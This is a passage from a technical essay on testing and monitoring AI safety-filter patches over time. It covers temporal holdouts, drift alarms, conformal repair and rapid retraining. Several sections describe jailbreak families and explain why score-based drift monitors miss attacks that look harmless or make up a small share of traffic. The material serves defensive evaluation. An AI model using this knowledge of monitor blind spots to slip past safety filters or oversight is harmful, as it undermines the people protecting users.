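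The report should give the average gain, the share of origins at which the patch backfired, and the worst result. The average alone can hide serious failures, as it did in Liu's click data. The developer should also decide in advance how large a loss counts as a backfire, so that tiny random differences don't inflate the count.

### Is the patch out of date, or are the data harder?

A patch can do worse on later data even if it is still the best possible patch of its kind. Iovine and colleagues separate the two explanations by training a second model on the later period. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained in period t and tested in period τ, their ratio is

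g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A ratio near 1 means that newer training data would have helped little. In one example, a model that guesses the sex of students in American yearbook photographs was 99% accurate on photographs from around 1970 and 77% accurate on later ones. The average ratio for the later photographs was about 0.9, which implies that models trained on them would have reached about 86%. Of the 22-point drop, roughly 13 points came from the later photographs being harder and 9 from the model being out of date.

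The same method works for a patch. The developer divides the later data in two, refits the patch on one half, and tests the old and refitted versions on the other. For an error measure such as ECE,

total increase = (old patch − refitted patch) + (refitted patch − original result)

The January filter's recalibrated ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.030 by July. If refitting the patch on July data lowers the ECE to 0.012, nearly all of the increase came from the old patch being out of date. If refitting only lowers it to 0.028, the developer needs a different kind of correction or a better classifier.

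When the patch is a threshold, the comparison has to include the TPR, because refitting restores the intended FPR almost by definition. In the earlier examples with normally distributed scores, refitting the threshold to benign scores would fully restore the TPR if every score had fallen by the same amount, but would not raise it at all if attackers had lowered only the scores of harmful prompts.

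The refitted patch is only a diagnostic tool. It uses labels that nobody would have at the origin, so its results don't belong in the main score. It can also be worse than the old patch if the later sample is small, as Sun and colleagues found. Iovine and colleagues cap their ratio at 1 in such cases. A developer would do better to report the uncapped value, since a ratio above 1 is a sign that the refitted patch is a poor standard of comparison.

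### When later data are scarce

A company may find only 20 confirmed attacks a month, too few to measure a patch's current benefit. It can add results from earlier months, but those may no longer be representative. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents a method for choosing how many earlier months to include.

Let m_k be the average gain from the patch over the last k months, and u_k the margin of sampling error around it. A longer window has a smaller margin but may include outdated months. The method estimates that second problem by comparing each window with every shorter one:

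B_k = the largest value of |m_k − m_i| − (u_k + u_i) for i up to k, or 0 if none is positive

The subtraction allows for differences that could be due to chance. The method then picks the window with the smallest B_k + u_k. This invented example compares only three windows and gives values in percentage points.

| Window | Average gain | Sampling margin | Estimated bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
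| 1 month | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The latest month is too noisy to use alone, and the twelve-month average is suspiciously high compared with the last three months. The method therefore uses the last three months, which gives an estimated gain of 2 points, not 6.

Han and colleagues prove that, for independent data, the error of this estimate is close to that of the best window, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. They tested the method by using it to choose between prediction models. For apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly, choosing a model using the last four months of data gave a squared error of 0.069, compared with 0.095 for the longest window. For the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which changed slowly, long windows did best and a single week did worst. The adaptive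 method did not beat the best fixed window in either case, but it did much better than the worst. The experiments set one constant in the sampling margin to zero, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

The method keeps or drops whole months. A developer could instead give each month less weight as it ages. Thomas and colleagues found that, across 12 datasets, last year's score predicted a model's next score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did, which is a good reason to favour recent results. Both approaches estimate how well a patch works around now, so the patch still needs to be tested on data from after its origin.

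### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company runs a filter at the vendor's default threshold and is considering a patch that lowers it. The company scores a threshold in penalty points, adding the percentage of attacks missed to five times the percentage of harmless prompts blocked. The patch sets the threshold that gives the lowest penalty on a month of labelled prompts, and would stay in use for three months.

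The company has enough dated prompts for 12 monthly origins. At each origin, it leaves a two-week gap for labels, removes duplicates, and compares the patch with the default threshold over the next three months. At the first origin, the default misses 30% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless prompts, for a loss of 35. The patch misses 20% and blocks 1.8%, which lowers the loss by 6 points to 29.

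| Origin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | +6 | +7 | +5 | +4 | +3 | −1 | −4 | −9 | −2 | +4 | +5 | +6 |

The patch gains 2 points on average. It makes results worse at 4 of the 12 origins, and the largest loss is 9 points.

Twelve origins say little about the true backfire rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. With p for the observed share, n for the number of origins and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

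[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 4/12 and n = 12, this gives (0.493 ± 0.311) / 1.320, so the patch might backfire anywhere from about 14% to 61% of the time. Even with no backfires in 12 tests, the upper limit would be 24%.

The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes the 12 results are independent. Each test lasts three months and a new one starts every month, so neighbouring tests share two months of data. *4Cast Lab* notes that overlapping forecast errors are correlated even when the forecasts are as good as possible. The four backfires are consecutive, and each of their test periods includes month 8 or month 9. A single episode, such as a product launch that brought in unusual harmless prompts, could have caused them all.

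Only four of the tests can be chosen without overlap, such as those at origins 1, 4, 7 and 10. The patch backfires in one of those four, which gives an interval of about 5% to 70% for the backfire rate. The test can therefore expose a dangerous patch, but it can't measure the backfire rate precisely. Measuring a rate near one third to within 10 points would take about 85 non-overlapping tests, or 21 years of data.

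Before seeing the results, the company decided to install the patch only if the average gain was positive, the patch backfired at no more than three origins, and no loss exceeded 5 points. The patch meets only the first condition, so the company keeps the default threshold.

The company then looks more closely at origin 8, where the patch blocked 5% of harmless prompts and incurred a penalty of 43 points, against 34 for the default. A threshold refitted on half of the prompts from those three months incurs 32 points on the other half. A lower penalty was therefore still possible, and the old patch failed because it was out of date. The company might now propose a patch that lasts only one month. It would have to test that version on prompts from after month 14, because it chose the shorter life after seeing the results from the first 14 months.

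## Can monitoring or frequent refitting replace the test?

A temporal holdout can only test a patch on past periods. The next attack may not resemble anything in the stored data, and Capponi and colleagues proved that more historical data can't remove that risk. Testing is also imprecise, as the wide interval from 12 monthly origins showed. A developer might reasonably prefer to release the patch, watch it closely and repair it quickly.

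Simple arithmetic supports this view. If all errors are equally serious,

harm = extra errors per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

A fast response can make up for a high failure rate if the monitoring detects lost accuracy and the repair works on later traffic. Suppose a failed patch lets through 20 extra attacks a day. A company that notices within a day and repairs the patch the next day lets through 40, while one that tested the patch carefully but reviews it only every three months could let through 1,800.

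### What a drift alarm detects

Labels for safety filters arrive late or never, so a monitor often has only the filter's scores to watch. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this kind of monitoring on two small text classifiers (a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two language models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma).

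The monitor stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and keeps a sliding window of the same number of recent scores. After each new prompt it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

D = the largest value of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 98% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 68% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold. To set it, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima.

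Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five changed collections: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful requests buried in long texts, public jailbreaks, and requests with machine-optimised endings. In 694 of 800 streams (86.8%), the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. The other 106 streams failed because of false alarms, as the monitor never missed a change. With the shorter window, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts, which a busy chatbot receives in seconds.

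These results provide little information about lost accuracy, as Leong acknowledges. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a perfect classifier would also have set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts high scores. In the long-text collection, the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which left only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 examples. The alarm still went off after an average of 25 to 47 prompts, depending on the classifier.

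The monitor can also raise no alarm while the filter fails. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts that had been altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores detected no change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard still scored most of the prompts as harmful, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The exact rates mean little with so few prompts, but the problem is general because an attack that scores like a harmless prompt doesn't change the distribution of scores.

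Rare attacks are hard to detect even when their scores look unusual. If a share ε of traffic changes and the rest stays the same, the new distribution of scores is (1 − ε)F + εG, where F is the old distribution and G is the distribution for the changed part. The true distance between the old and new distributions is ε times the distance between F and G, so it can't exceed ε. A new attack that makes up 1% of traffic therefore moves the measured distance D by at most 0.01, apart from random noise, while the alarm threshold in one of Leong's set-ups was 0.29. In a simulation, 20% of traffic had to change before the sliding-window test raised the alarm in 80% of streams. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same rate when only 4% changed, but it took about 930 prompts.

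One of the five collections is labeled "temporal", but it contains undated public jailbreaks, some of which may be older than the classifiers' training data. Leong's study therefore measures how quickly a monitor detects an abrupt change. It does not show how the monitor would handle the slow drift of real traffic from January to July.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

Leong had set the alarm thresholds on harmless prompts from a single collection. When the harmless traffic came from five sources, including chat, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The rate could be higher on real traffic, because Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample brought the 23.4% rate down to 2.6%. In two runs of the same experiment,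 CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one and stayed below 7% in the other.

A drift alarm is also a patch, because its threshold is set from past benign prompts. It fails when those prompts stop being typical, just as the filter thresholds failed when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated prompts to real users. Leong recommends a reference window that moves forward with the traffic. This should reduce false alarms from harmless drift, but the alarm could also miss a slow decline in the filter as that decline becomes part of the reference.

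Monitors in other fields have the same difficulty. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a highly significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on census data in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm every day when there were 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days when there were 200. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the changes that Singh introduced.

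A more useful alarm would respond only to changes that make the model worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. It monitors disagreement between predictive models, and they tested it on standard benchmarks and hospital data. For a probe on an updated model, the estimated-rate check comes closer to measuring an actual error rate, but only for false alarms.

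### A repair that did nothing

In Leong's design, an alarm also starts an automatic repair based on conformal prediction. This method replaces the filter's single label with a set of possible labels, chosen to contain the right one about 90% of the time. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains.

The 90% figure holds only while new prompts resemble the labelled prompts used for calibration. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic, which is meant to restore the 90% figure. It trains a logistic regression to tell the embeddings of calibration prompts from those of new prompts, converts the result into a weight for each calibration prompt, and limits the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

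For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so all 300 calibration prompts were scored as equally unlike the new traffic and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights barely change the calibration, so the repair had almost no effect, and the software reported no error. The table shows how often the set contained the right label when the new traffic was paraphrased harmful requests.

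| Classifier | Before the change | After, without repair | After, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Effective sample size, a common health check, would have been misleading here. For weights w, it equals (Σw)² / Σw², which is highest when all the weights are equal. It reached its maximum of 300 in the failed repairs, although analysts usually read a high value as a good sign.

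Leong partly fixed the problem by compressing each embedding to 32 numbers before fitting the regression. This raised Llama Guard's figure on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. Leong did not measure the gain on other kinds of change, or how often the repaired system abstained. The answer "harmful or harmless" always contains the right label, so part of the gain could come from abstaining more often, which would leave more cases for human reviewers.

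Even a correct alarm followed by a working repair can make predictions worse. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) generated 2,000 artificial data streams, each with one sudden change. Their models learned continuously and restarted from scratch after each alarm. Restarting clearly helped when the change reversed the labels. But on the streams with the mildest change, runs in which the detector caught the change had higher error than runs with no restarts. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector.

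A restart discards knowledge that is still valid along with knowledge that is out of date, so it helps only when enough has changed. Resetting a filter's threshold discards much less than restarting a whole model, so unnecessary repairs may do less harm to safety patches, but none of these studies measured that.

### Refitting on a schedule or a trigger

A developer can avoid relying on alarms by refitting at fixed intervals. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* compares this with other policies on 1.35 million loans. The researchers trained a default-prediction model on loans made before 2010 and followed it from 2010 through 2018.

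The first policy left the model unchanged. The second fitted a new isotonic map every year to the previous year's loans, and the third retrained the model every year on the previous three years. The fourth, triggered repair, compared each year's loans with those of recent years. It did nothing if the difference was small, recalibrated the model if the difference was moderate and ECE was above a limit, and retrained the model if the difference was large. When it retrained the model, it also recalibrated it if ECE or AUROC had crossed a limit.

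Besides the average errors, the study measured volatility,

V = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (|A_t − A_{t−1}| + |C_t − C_{t−1}|)

where A_t is AUROC in year t, C_t is ECE and T is the number of years. The cost column uses the study's own weights, 1 for a recalibration and 5 for a retraining.

| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
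| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered repair | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration cut the mean ECE by about a quarter but raised volatility by almost a third. Recalibration hardly affects AUROC, so the extra volatility must come from larger swings in ECE. The study suggests that each new calibration map partly fits the peculiarities of the year before. Volatility alone is a poor guide because it counts improvements as well as deteriorations, and a model that was equally bad every year would score zero. A second measure in the study, which counts only the years when performance fell, was also highest for yearly recalibration (0.024) and lowest for yearly retraining (0.014).

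Triggered repair had the lowest volatility, at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. But its probabilities were hardly better than the untouched model's, and yearly recalibration gave a lower ECE at a lower cost. The cost comparison also isn't quite even. The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which comes to 7 by the study's weights. The reported 12 apparently includes the model's initial training, which wasn't counted for the untouched model.

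The larger problem is how the researchers chose the triggers. They took the candidate drift thresholds from the drift values seen between 2010 and 2018, which gave 23 distinct policies. They then ran all 23 on those same years and picked the one with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. Nobody could have chosen a policy this way in 2010, because the choice depended on data from later years. A fair test would choose the triggers on, say, 2010 to 2014 and judge them on 2015 to 2018. When Liu tested a gate that way, it was no better than recalibrating every time.

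Even with hindsight, one of the triggered repairs, the second recalibration, seems to have made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The chosen policy had a mean ECE of 0.032, while another policy in the study, which retrained once and recalibrated only once, had a mean ECE of 0.026 and almost the same AUROC. The second recalibration did make performance steadier from year to year, so selecting for low volatility will favor it despite the loss of accuracy.

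The differences in volatility are also uncertain. The study's 95% intervals for the four policies overlap widely, and the interval for the untouched model, 0.033 to 0.078, doesn't contain its measured value of 0.032. The interval probably misses this value because the researchers resampled the nine years in random order, which creates jumps between years that were never adjacent. They also assumed that all of a year's defaults were known at that year's evaluation, although a borrower who takes out a loan in December may default much later. With realistic delays, both the yearly maps and the triggers would have to rely on older outcomes.

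### Retraining within a day

The best evidence for fast repair of a real safety filter comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrains its filter, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, whenever a new threat gets past it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when updates were manual. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the security team after two failed attempts.

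A round begins when that team confirms a threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Other language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts of the same type. The system keeps every prompt that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new filter on these prompts and all the data kept from earlier rounds.

The system releases the new filter if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. "Closed" therefore means that the filter learned a threat the company already knew about. The release rule doesn't test the filter on later threats or separately limit its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. The researchers also tracked six general safety benchmarks, and performance on them held up.

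Their results do allow a rough test on later threats, because they scored every version of the filter on all six threats they studied in detail. In the table, the "version in use" is the filter that was running when each threat arrived, with all earlier updates applied.

| New threat | Original filter | Version in use | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
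| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update fixed its own threat almost completely. The updates also helped a little with later threats. The version in use when each threat arrived scored 3 to 11 points above the original filter, and none of the five comparisons shows an update making the filter worse. But the researchers picked these threats because the filter had missed them, so we should expect low scores on arrival, and the table can't show how the filter did against all later attacks.

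A release test on known threats can miss a drop in performance on later ones. After the first round of training on role-play jailbreaks, one new filter scored 93.5 on them, just short of the required 95. A further stage of reinforcement learning raised this to 98.4 and improved the scores on all four earlier threats, but it lowered the score on the next threat, requests in mathematical notation, from 73.2 to 68.7. In an earlier round, the same stage had slightly raised the score on a later threat. The release rule used only scores on known threats, so it could not have distinguished these two cases.

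In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a research system designed to remove the human confirmation step. They built it from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It flags any prompt whose internal representation is unusually far from those of the training prompts, then updates the filter with LoRA. Detection of a new attack peaked after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, and F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85.

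Those tests are much easier than testing on a later month of traffic. The researchers made ten types of jailbreak by applying known methods to stored requests, and presented them one type at a time. They tested each update on 50 more prompts made by the same method, and many of these methods wrap every request in the same template. The simulated order of the attacks was unrelated to when they first appeared. In a longer run, one filter learned all ten attacks in turn. After each step, the researchers tested it only on the attack it had just learned, so the run doesn't show whether it still caught the earlier ones.

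The updates also used only flagged prompts that the researchers knew to be jailbreaks. The reported precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If it did the same on live traffic in which 0.1% of prompts were jailbreaks, it would flag about 36 ordinary prompts for every jailbreak. Treating every flagged prompt as an attack would then train the filter to block harmless requests.

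When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, its detector never flagged the false claims about territory or the misinformation about physical harm, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. The filter therefore never updated, and its F1 on the territorial claims stayed at 18.8.

### Delay, missing labels and the next patch

None of these studies measures the full delay in the formula at the start of this section, from the first missed attack to a working repair. Leong's delay of 40 prompts ends at the alarm, and Sangfor's delay of 16 to 24 hours starts at about the time a person confirms the threat. Sangfor learned of many new harm categories from customers' reports. The company also searches its traffic automatically for unfamiliar topics, but it sends a group of similar prompts to reviewers only once the group contains 30 prompts. If one such prompt arrived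 each day, the group would take about a month to reach reviewers, while the repair could then take a day.

Labelling a random sample of traffic would measure accuracy directly, but missed attacks are so rare that this would be slow. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are harmful and the filter catches 80% of them. One prompt in 5,000 is then a missed attack, and a team that labels 1,000 random prompts a day would expect to find six in a month. If the TPR fell to 40%, the team would expect 18 and could detect the change after a few weeks. If it fell only to 70%, the team would expect nine, and an increase from six to nine could easily be due to chance. False alarms are far easier to monitor, since at an FPR of 1% the same sample would contain about ten every day. Self-training requires no new labels, but the self-trained detector in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* missed most attacks from unfamiliar families.

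Frequent refitting also helps less than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the repair works. Suppose each patch backfires with probability p, and one that backfires does harm until it is replaced. A company that refits every day then spends the same expected share of its time, p, with a harmful patch as one that refits every quarter, because its failures are shorter but more frequent. Refitting more often reduces that share only if fresher patches backfire less often, which has to be tested on data from after the fitting period. In Liu's click data, even corrections fitted to the previous six hours often backfired.

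Monitoring can still catch failures that no stored data would have revealed. A holdout built from Sangfor's traffic in March could not have included an attack in classical Chinese that first appeared in April. Monitoring also limits the damage when a well-tested patch meets such an attack. But an alarm threshold, a refitting schedule and a release rule are all chosen using past data, and a developer can test them together in the same way as a single patch. The only difference is that the procedure can raise alarms and install repairs during each test period, while a single patch stays fixed. A test of this kind that included an abrupt change would have exposed the ineffective repair in Leong's study.

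## Should a temporal holdout be required before deployment?

The case for requiring one is short:

1. Developers fit patches to past data and use them on data that arrive later.
2. A random holdout doesn't measure how a patch performs on later data.
3. Patches backfire often enough to matter.
4. A temporal holdout costs little when the stored data have dates.
5. Therefore, developers should test every patch on later data before they deploy it.

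The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a patch's performance over past intervals helps predict its performance in the next one. Most of the serious objections concern that premise.

### How well the premises hold

Almost by definition, developers fit patches to past data. The exceptions are controls with no fitted numbers, such as a blocklist of exact jailbreak texts.

A random holdout can mislead a release decision, as it would have with Liu's click data. Suppose a company releases a model only if its ECE is below 0.006. In Liu's first training run, all three models would pass on the random holdout but fail on the first day after training. When training ended one day later, only logistic regression would fail on the first day after training. These were advertising models, so the gap between random and later data could be larger or smaller for a chatbot's filter.

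The evidence on backfires is mixed. About a third of Liu's six-hour corrections made predictions worse, while updating clinical models usually helped, and neither figure comes from an AI safety filter. The backfire rate alone also can't settle whether testing is worthwhile, because a test sometimes rejects good patches. Let p be the share of patches that backfire, L the loss from a backfire and G the gain from a good patch. If the test rejects a share c of the backfiring patches and a share w of the good ones, it does more good than installing every patch, ignoring the cost of the test itself, when

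p × c × L > (1 − p) × w × G

If a third of patches backfire and losses are as large as gains, the test must reject bad patches at more than twice the rate of good ones to do more good than harm. If only a tenth backfire, it must reject bad patches at more than nine times the rate of good ones. But if a tenth backfire and losses are ten times as large as gains, even a test that rejected patches at random would do slightly more good than harm.

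Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Liu calculates that refitting corrections every hour for three models, using 24 hours of data each time, would take about two hours of processor time a month. For a probe, unless the developer kept the activations, it also has to run the stored prompts through the language model.

Labelling takes more work, so the test is easy only when the stored data already have both dates and labels. A company that already labels 2,000 random prompts a month could run the test within days. A company with dated but unlabelled prompts would need about 30,000 labels to cover the 15 months in the earlier worked example, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

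### Will the next interval resemble the last?

A patch can pass at every past origin and still fail next month. Capponi and colleagues' proof implies that no test on historical data can rule this out, because two different futures can share the same past.

The problem also appears in ordinary data. At Liu's first origin, a rule predicting that corrections backfire only on the fourth test day was right for 92% of applications. At the second origin, the same rule was right for 58%, while predicting no backfires was right for 67%. Liu concludes that a single temporal holdout "does not suffice".

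A developer learns more when a patch fails the test than when it passes. If a patch made results worse on data from an ordinary past quarter, it could do so again, and the developer can look for the cause. A pass shows only that the patch held up under the changes in the historical data. Companies can therefore use the test to reject patches, but should treat a pass as valid for only a limited time.

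Rankings of patches can also be unstable. Platt scaling and isotonic regression swapped ranks between Liu's two origins. Song and Ding (2026) found in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* that method rankings can also reverse when only the length of the training history changes. They forecast daily returns for 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 and scored each method by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting zero. With 16 months of training data, a random forest scored 0.355 and a tuned linear model 0.352. With all the available history, the random forest fell to 0.295 and the linear model rose to 0.360.

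Song and Ding explain such reversals by splitting the score into parts:

R² = 2ag − g² − u

Here a measures how well the pattern of the forecasts matches the pattern of the outcomes, g is the size of the forecasts relative to the outcomes, and u is the variation between repeated training runs. If a is 0.6 and u is zero, forecasts with g = 0.6 score 0.36, and forecasts with the same pattern but twice the size score zero. A method can therefore drop in the ranking because its forecasts are too large, even if their pattern matches the outcomes as well as before.

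Developers should therefore compare candidate safety patches using the same length of fitting data that the patches will have in use. A comparison based on three years of history may lead them to choose the wrong method for a patch they refit every month. A lead as small as 0.003 is also a poor reason to replace a working patch. Reversals are less of a problem when comparing a patch with no patch, because the backfire count includes every origin at which the patch lost.

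### A later test can still be familiar

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, examined another way a temporal holdout can overstate a model's performance. They tested 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained on large datasets, on Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. All the test data came from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model, so no model could have memorised the answers.

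Pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups of series. A simple classical method ranked first on electricity, and no two methods differed significantly on exchange rates. The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model had 28% lower error than the best classical method. That model belongs to the TimesFM family, whose developers describe its training data as mostly older Wikipedia page views.

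To test whether page views suit every pretrained model, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series. TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places above Chronos models on page views, but only 0.09 places above them on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain TimesFM's larger lead on page views. The researchers call a temporal holdout "necessary and not sufficient".

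The effect is modest and comes from one family of models, one subject and one origin. TimesFM could also be better at page views for some reason other than its training data. The 28% figure is relative to classical methods that learn from one series at a time. A neural network trained on earlier page views from the same benchmark did much better than those methods, and TimesFM's error was only 11% lower than that network's.

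A safety filter built on a language model could have the same advantage, because the model's training data may include many jailbreaks. New prompts that reuse the old templates would then be easy for the filter to catch, even if attackers wrote them last week. The test result still applies if the filter will keep receiving similar prompts, but it is misleading if the company takes a pass as evidence about a new product or a new family of attacks.

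The developer can remove one attack family at a time from the fitting data, as Zaro did for network attacks, while keeping the split by date. The developer can also use only origins that come after the release of every model in the system, but this leaves less data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had eight months of outcomes for their monthly forecasts instead of the usual 18. If a company built its filter on a model released in August, a test in December would have about four months of suitable prompts.

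### Attackers, missing labels and stale data

A temporal holdout contains attacks that people tried against the old filter. Once the developer installs a patch, attackers can look for wordings that get past it, so the true positive rate measured on the holdout is probably too high. The false positive rate is more reliable, because most harmless users have no reason to probe the filter. The developer can reduce the problem by having testers attack the patched system before release, and should treat the true positive rate on stored attacks as a best case.

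Missing labels are a separate problem. To estimate how many attacks got through, reviewers have to label a random sample of the prompts that passed, and the developer has to weight each sampled prompt correctly.

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, and reviewers find that 400 of those are harmful. They also read 990 of the 99,000 prompts that passed, or one in 100, and find five harmful ones. This suggests that about 500 harmful prompts got through, so the TPR is about 400/900, or 44%. Without weighting those five by 100, the TPR would appear to be 99%. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five prompts. A 95% interval for the number of missed harmful prompts runs from about 160 to 1,170, which puts the TPR between 25% and 71%.

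Some labels depend on the model's response, which a blocked prompt doesn't have. The developer can generate one offline without showing it to the user. Piet and colleagues used a similar method to find jailbreaks in stored conversations.

Another objection is that holding back recent data for the test makes the patch out of date. In Song and Ding's formula for a linear model, if the true relation drifts at a constant rate, the main drift term in the error grows with the square of the average age of the fitting data. Twelve weekly observations that end last week have an average age of 6.5 weeks. If the developer reserves the latest 12 weeks for testing, the average age rises to 18.5 weeks and the drift term becomes about eight times as large.

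The developer can still use the held-out data by refitting after the test. If the fitting rule passes at past origins, the developer applies it to all the data up to today and installs the result. Nobody will have tested the new threshold on later data, so the developer should compare it with the thresholds from the test and explain any value far outside their range before release. Besides, the newest data are not always the best for fitting. Liu found that corrections fitted to the previous afternoon beat those fitted to the evening.

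### When a hole cannot wait

A temporal holdout uses stored prompts, so it usually takes days, not months. A newly discovered attack is the exception, because the company has no dated history of it. The company can still use stored benign prompts to measure, within hours, how many more harmless requests the patch would block.

Suppose a new jailbreak causes 50 units of harm a day, counting both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. A patch that works reduces this to 10, and one that backfires raises it to 70. If a third of such patches backfire, the expected harm is 30 units a day from releasing the patch immediately, compared with 50 from waiting.

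More generally, let p be the chance of a backfire, g the daily reduction in harm if the patch works, and b the daily increase if it backfires. Releasing at once is better than waiting when

(1 − p) × g > p × b

The length of the delay doesn't affect which choice is better, because each extra day adds the same expected difference. Here g is 40 and b is 20, so immediate release is better unless the chance of a backfire exceeds two-thirds. If the hole caused much less harm and a good patch reduced it by only 2 units a day, immediate release would be worse whenever that chance exceeded 9%.

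The company can also release the patch and test it afterwards. The table shows the expected harm over 90 days if the test takes 14 days. The imperfect test rejects 60% of patches that backfire and 10% of those that work.

| Policy | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once and never test | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Test first, then release if the patch passes | 2,473 | 2,879 |
| Release at once, test, and withdraw if the patch fails | 2,193 | 2,599 |

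With the imperfect test, waiting for the result does more harm than never testing. Releasing first and testing afterwards is best in both columns. These figures are for a patch that the company can undo quickly and whose failures do no lasting damage. A patch that loosened a block on weapons information would not meet the second condition.

Giving the patch an expiry date makes the later test hard to forget. Before release, the company sets the date, the conditions for passing and what will happen if the patch fails. It then runs the old filter in the background on the same traffic to compare it with the patch. Prompts that arrive after release are later than the fitting data, so they automatically form a temporal holdout.

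The time needed to collect labels determines the date. By Berlin's rule, measuring a 1% false positive rate to within half its value requires 1,600 benign prompts. A busy service can collect that many in minutes, but reviewers may need a week to label them. Attacks usually take longer to collect.

The company also has to decide what replaces an expired patch. Going back to the old filter would bring back the flaw that the patch fixed, so the company might instead use a broader temporary block or, as with Fable 5's biology questions, send requests to a less capable model. Without a safe replacement, staff will be under pressure to renew the patch whether or not it has passed its test.

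### Which patches need the full test?

The amount of testing should depend on how much harm a failure could do, how long the patch will stay in use and how easily users or staff would notice a problem. Loosening a filter needs stronger evidence than tightening it by the same amount, because users complain about wrongful refusals but missed attacks may leave no trace. In the table, a full test compares the patched and unpatched systems at several origins, with some attack families left out of the fitting data.

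| Patch | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Loosening a filter for weapons or cyberattack requests | Full test, plus new attempts to break the patched system |
| A new threshold rule or recalibration that will last for months | Full test |
| A steering vector or a new refusal setting | Full test, including harmful requests unrelated to its purpose |
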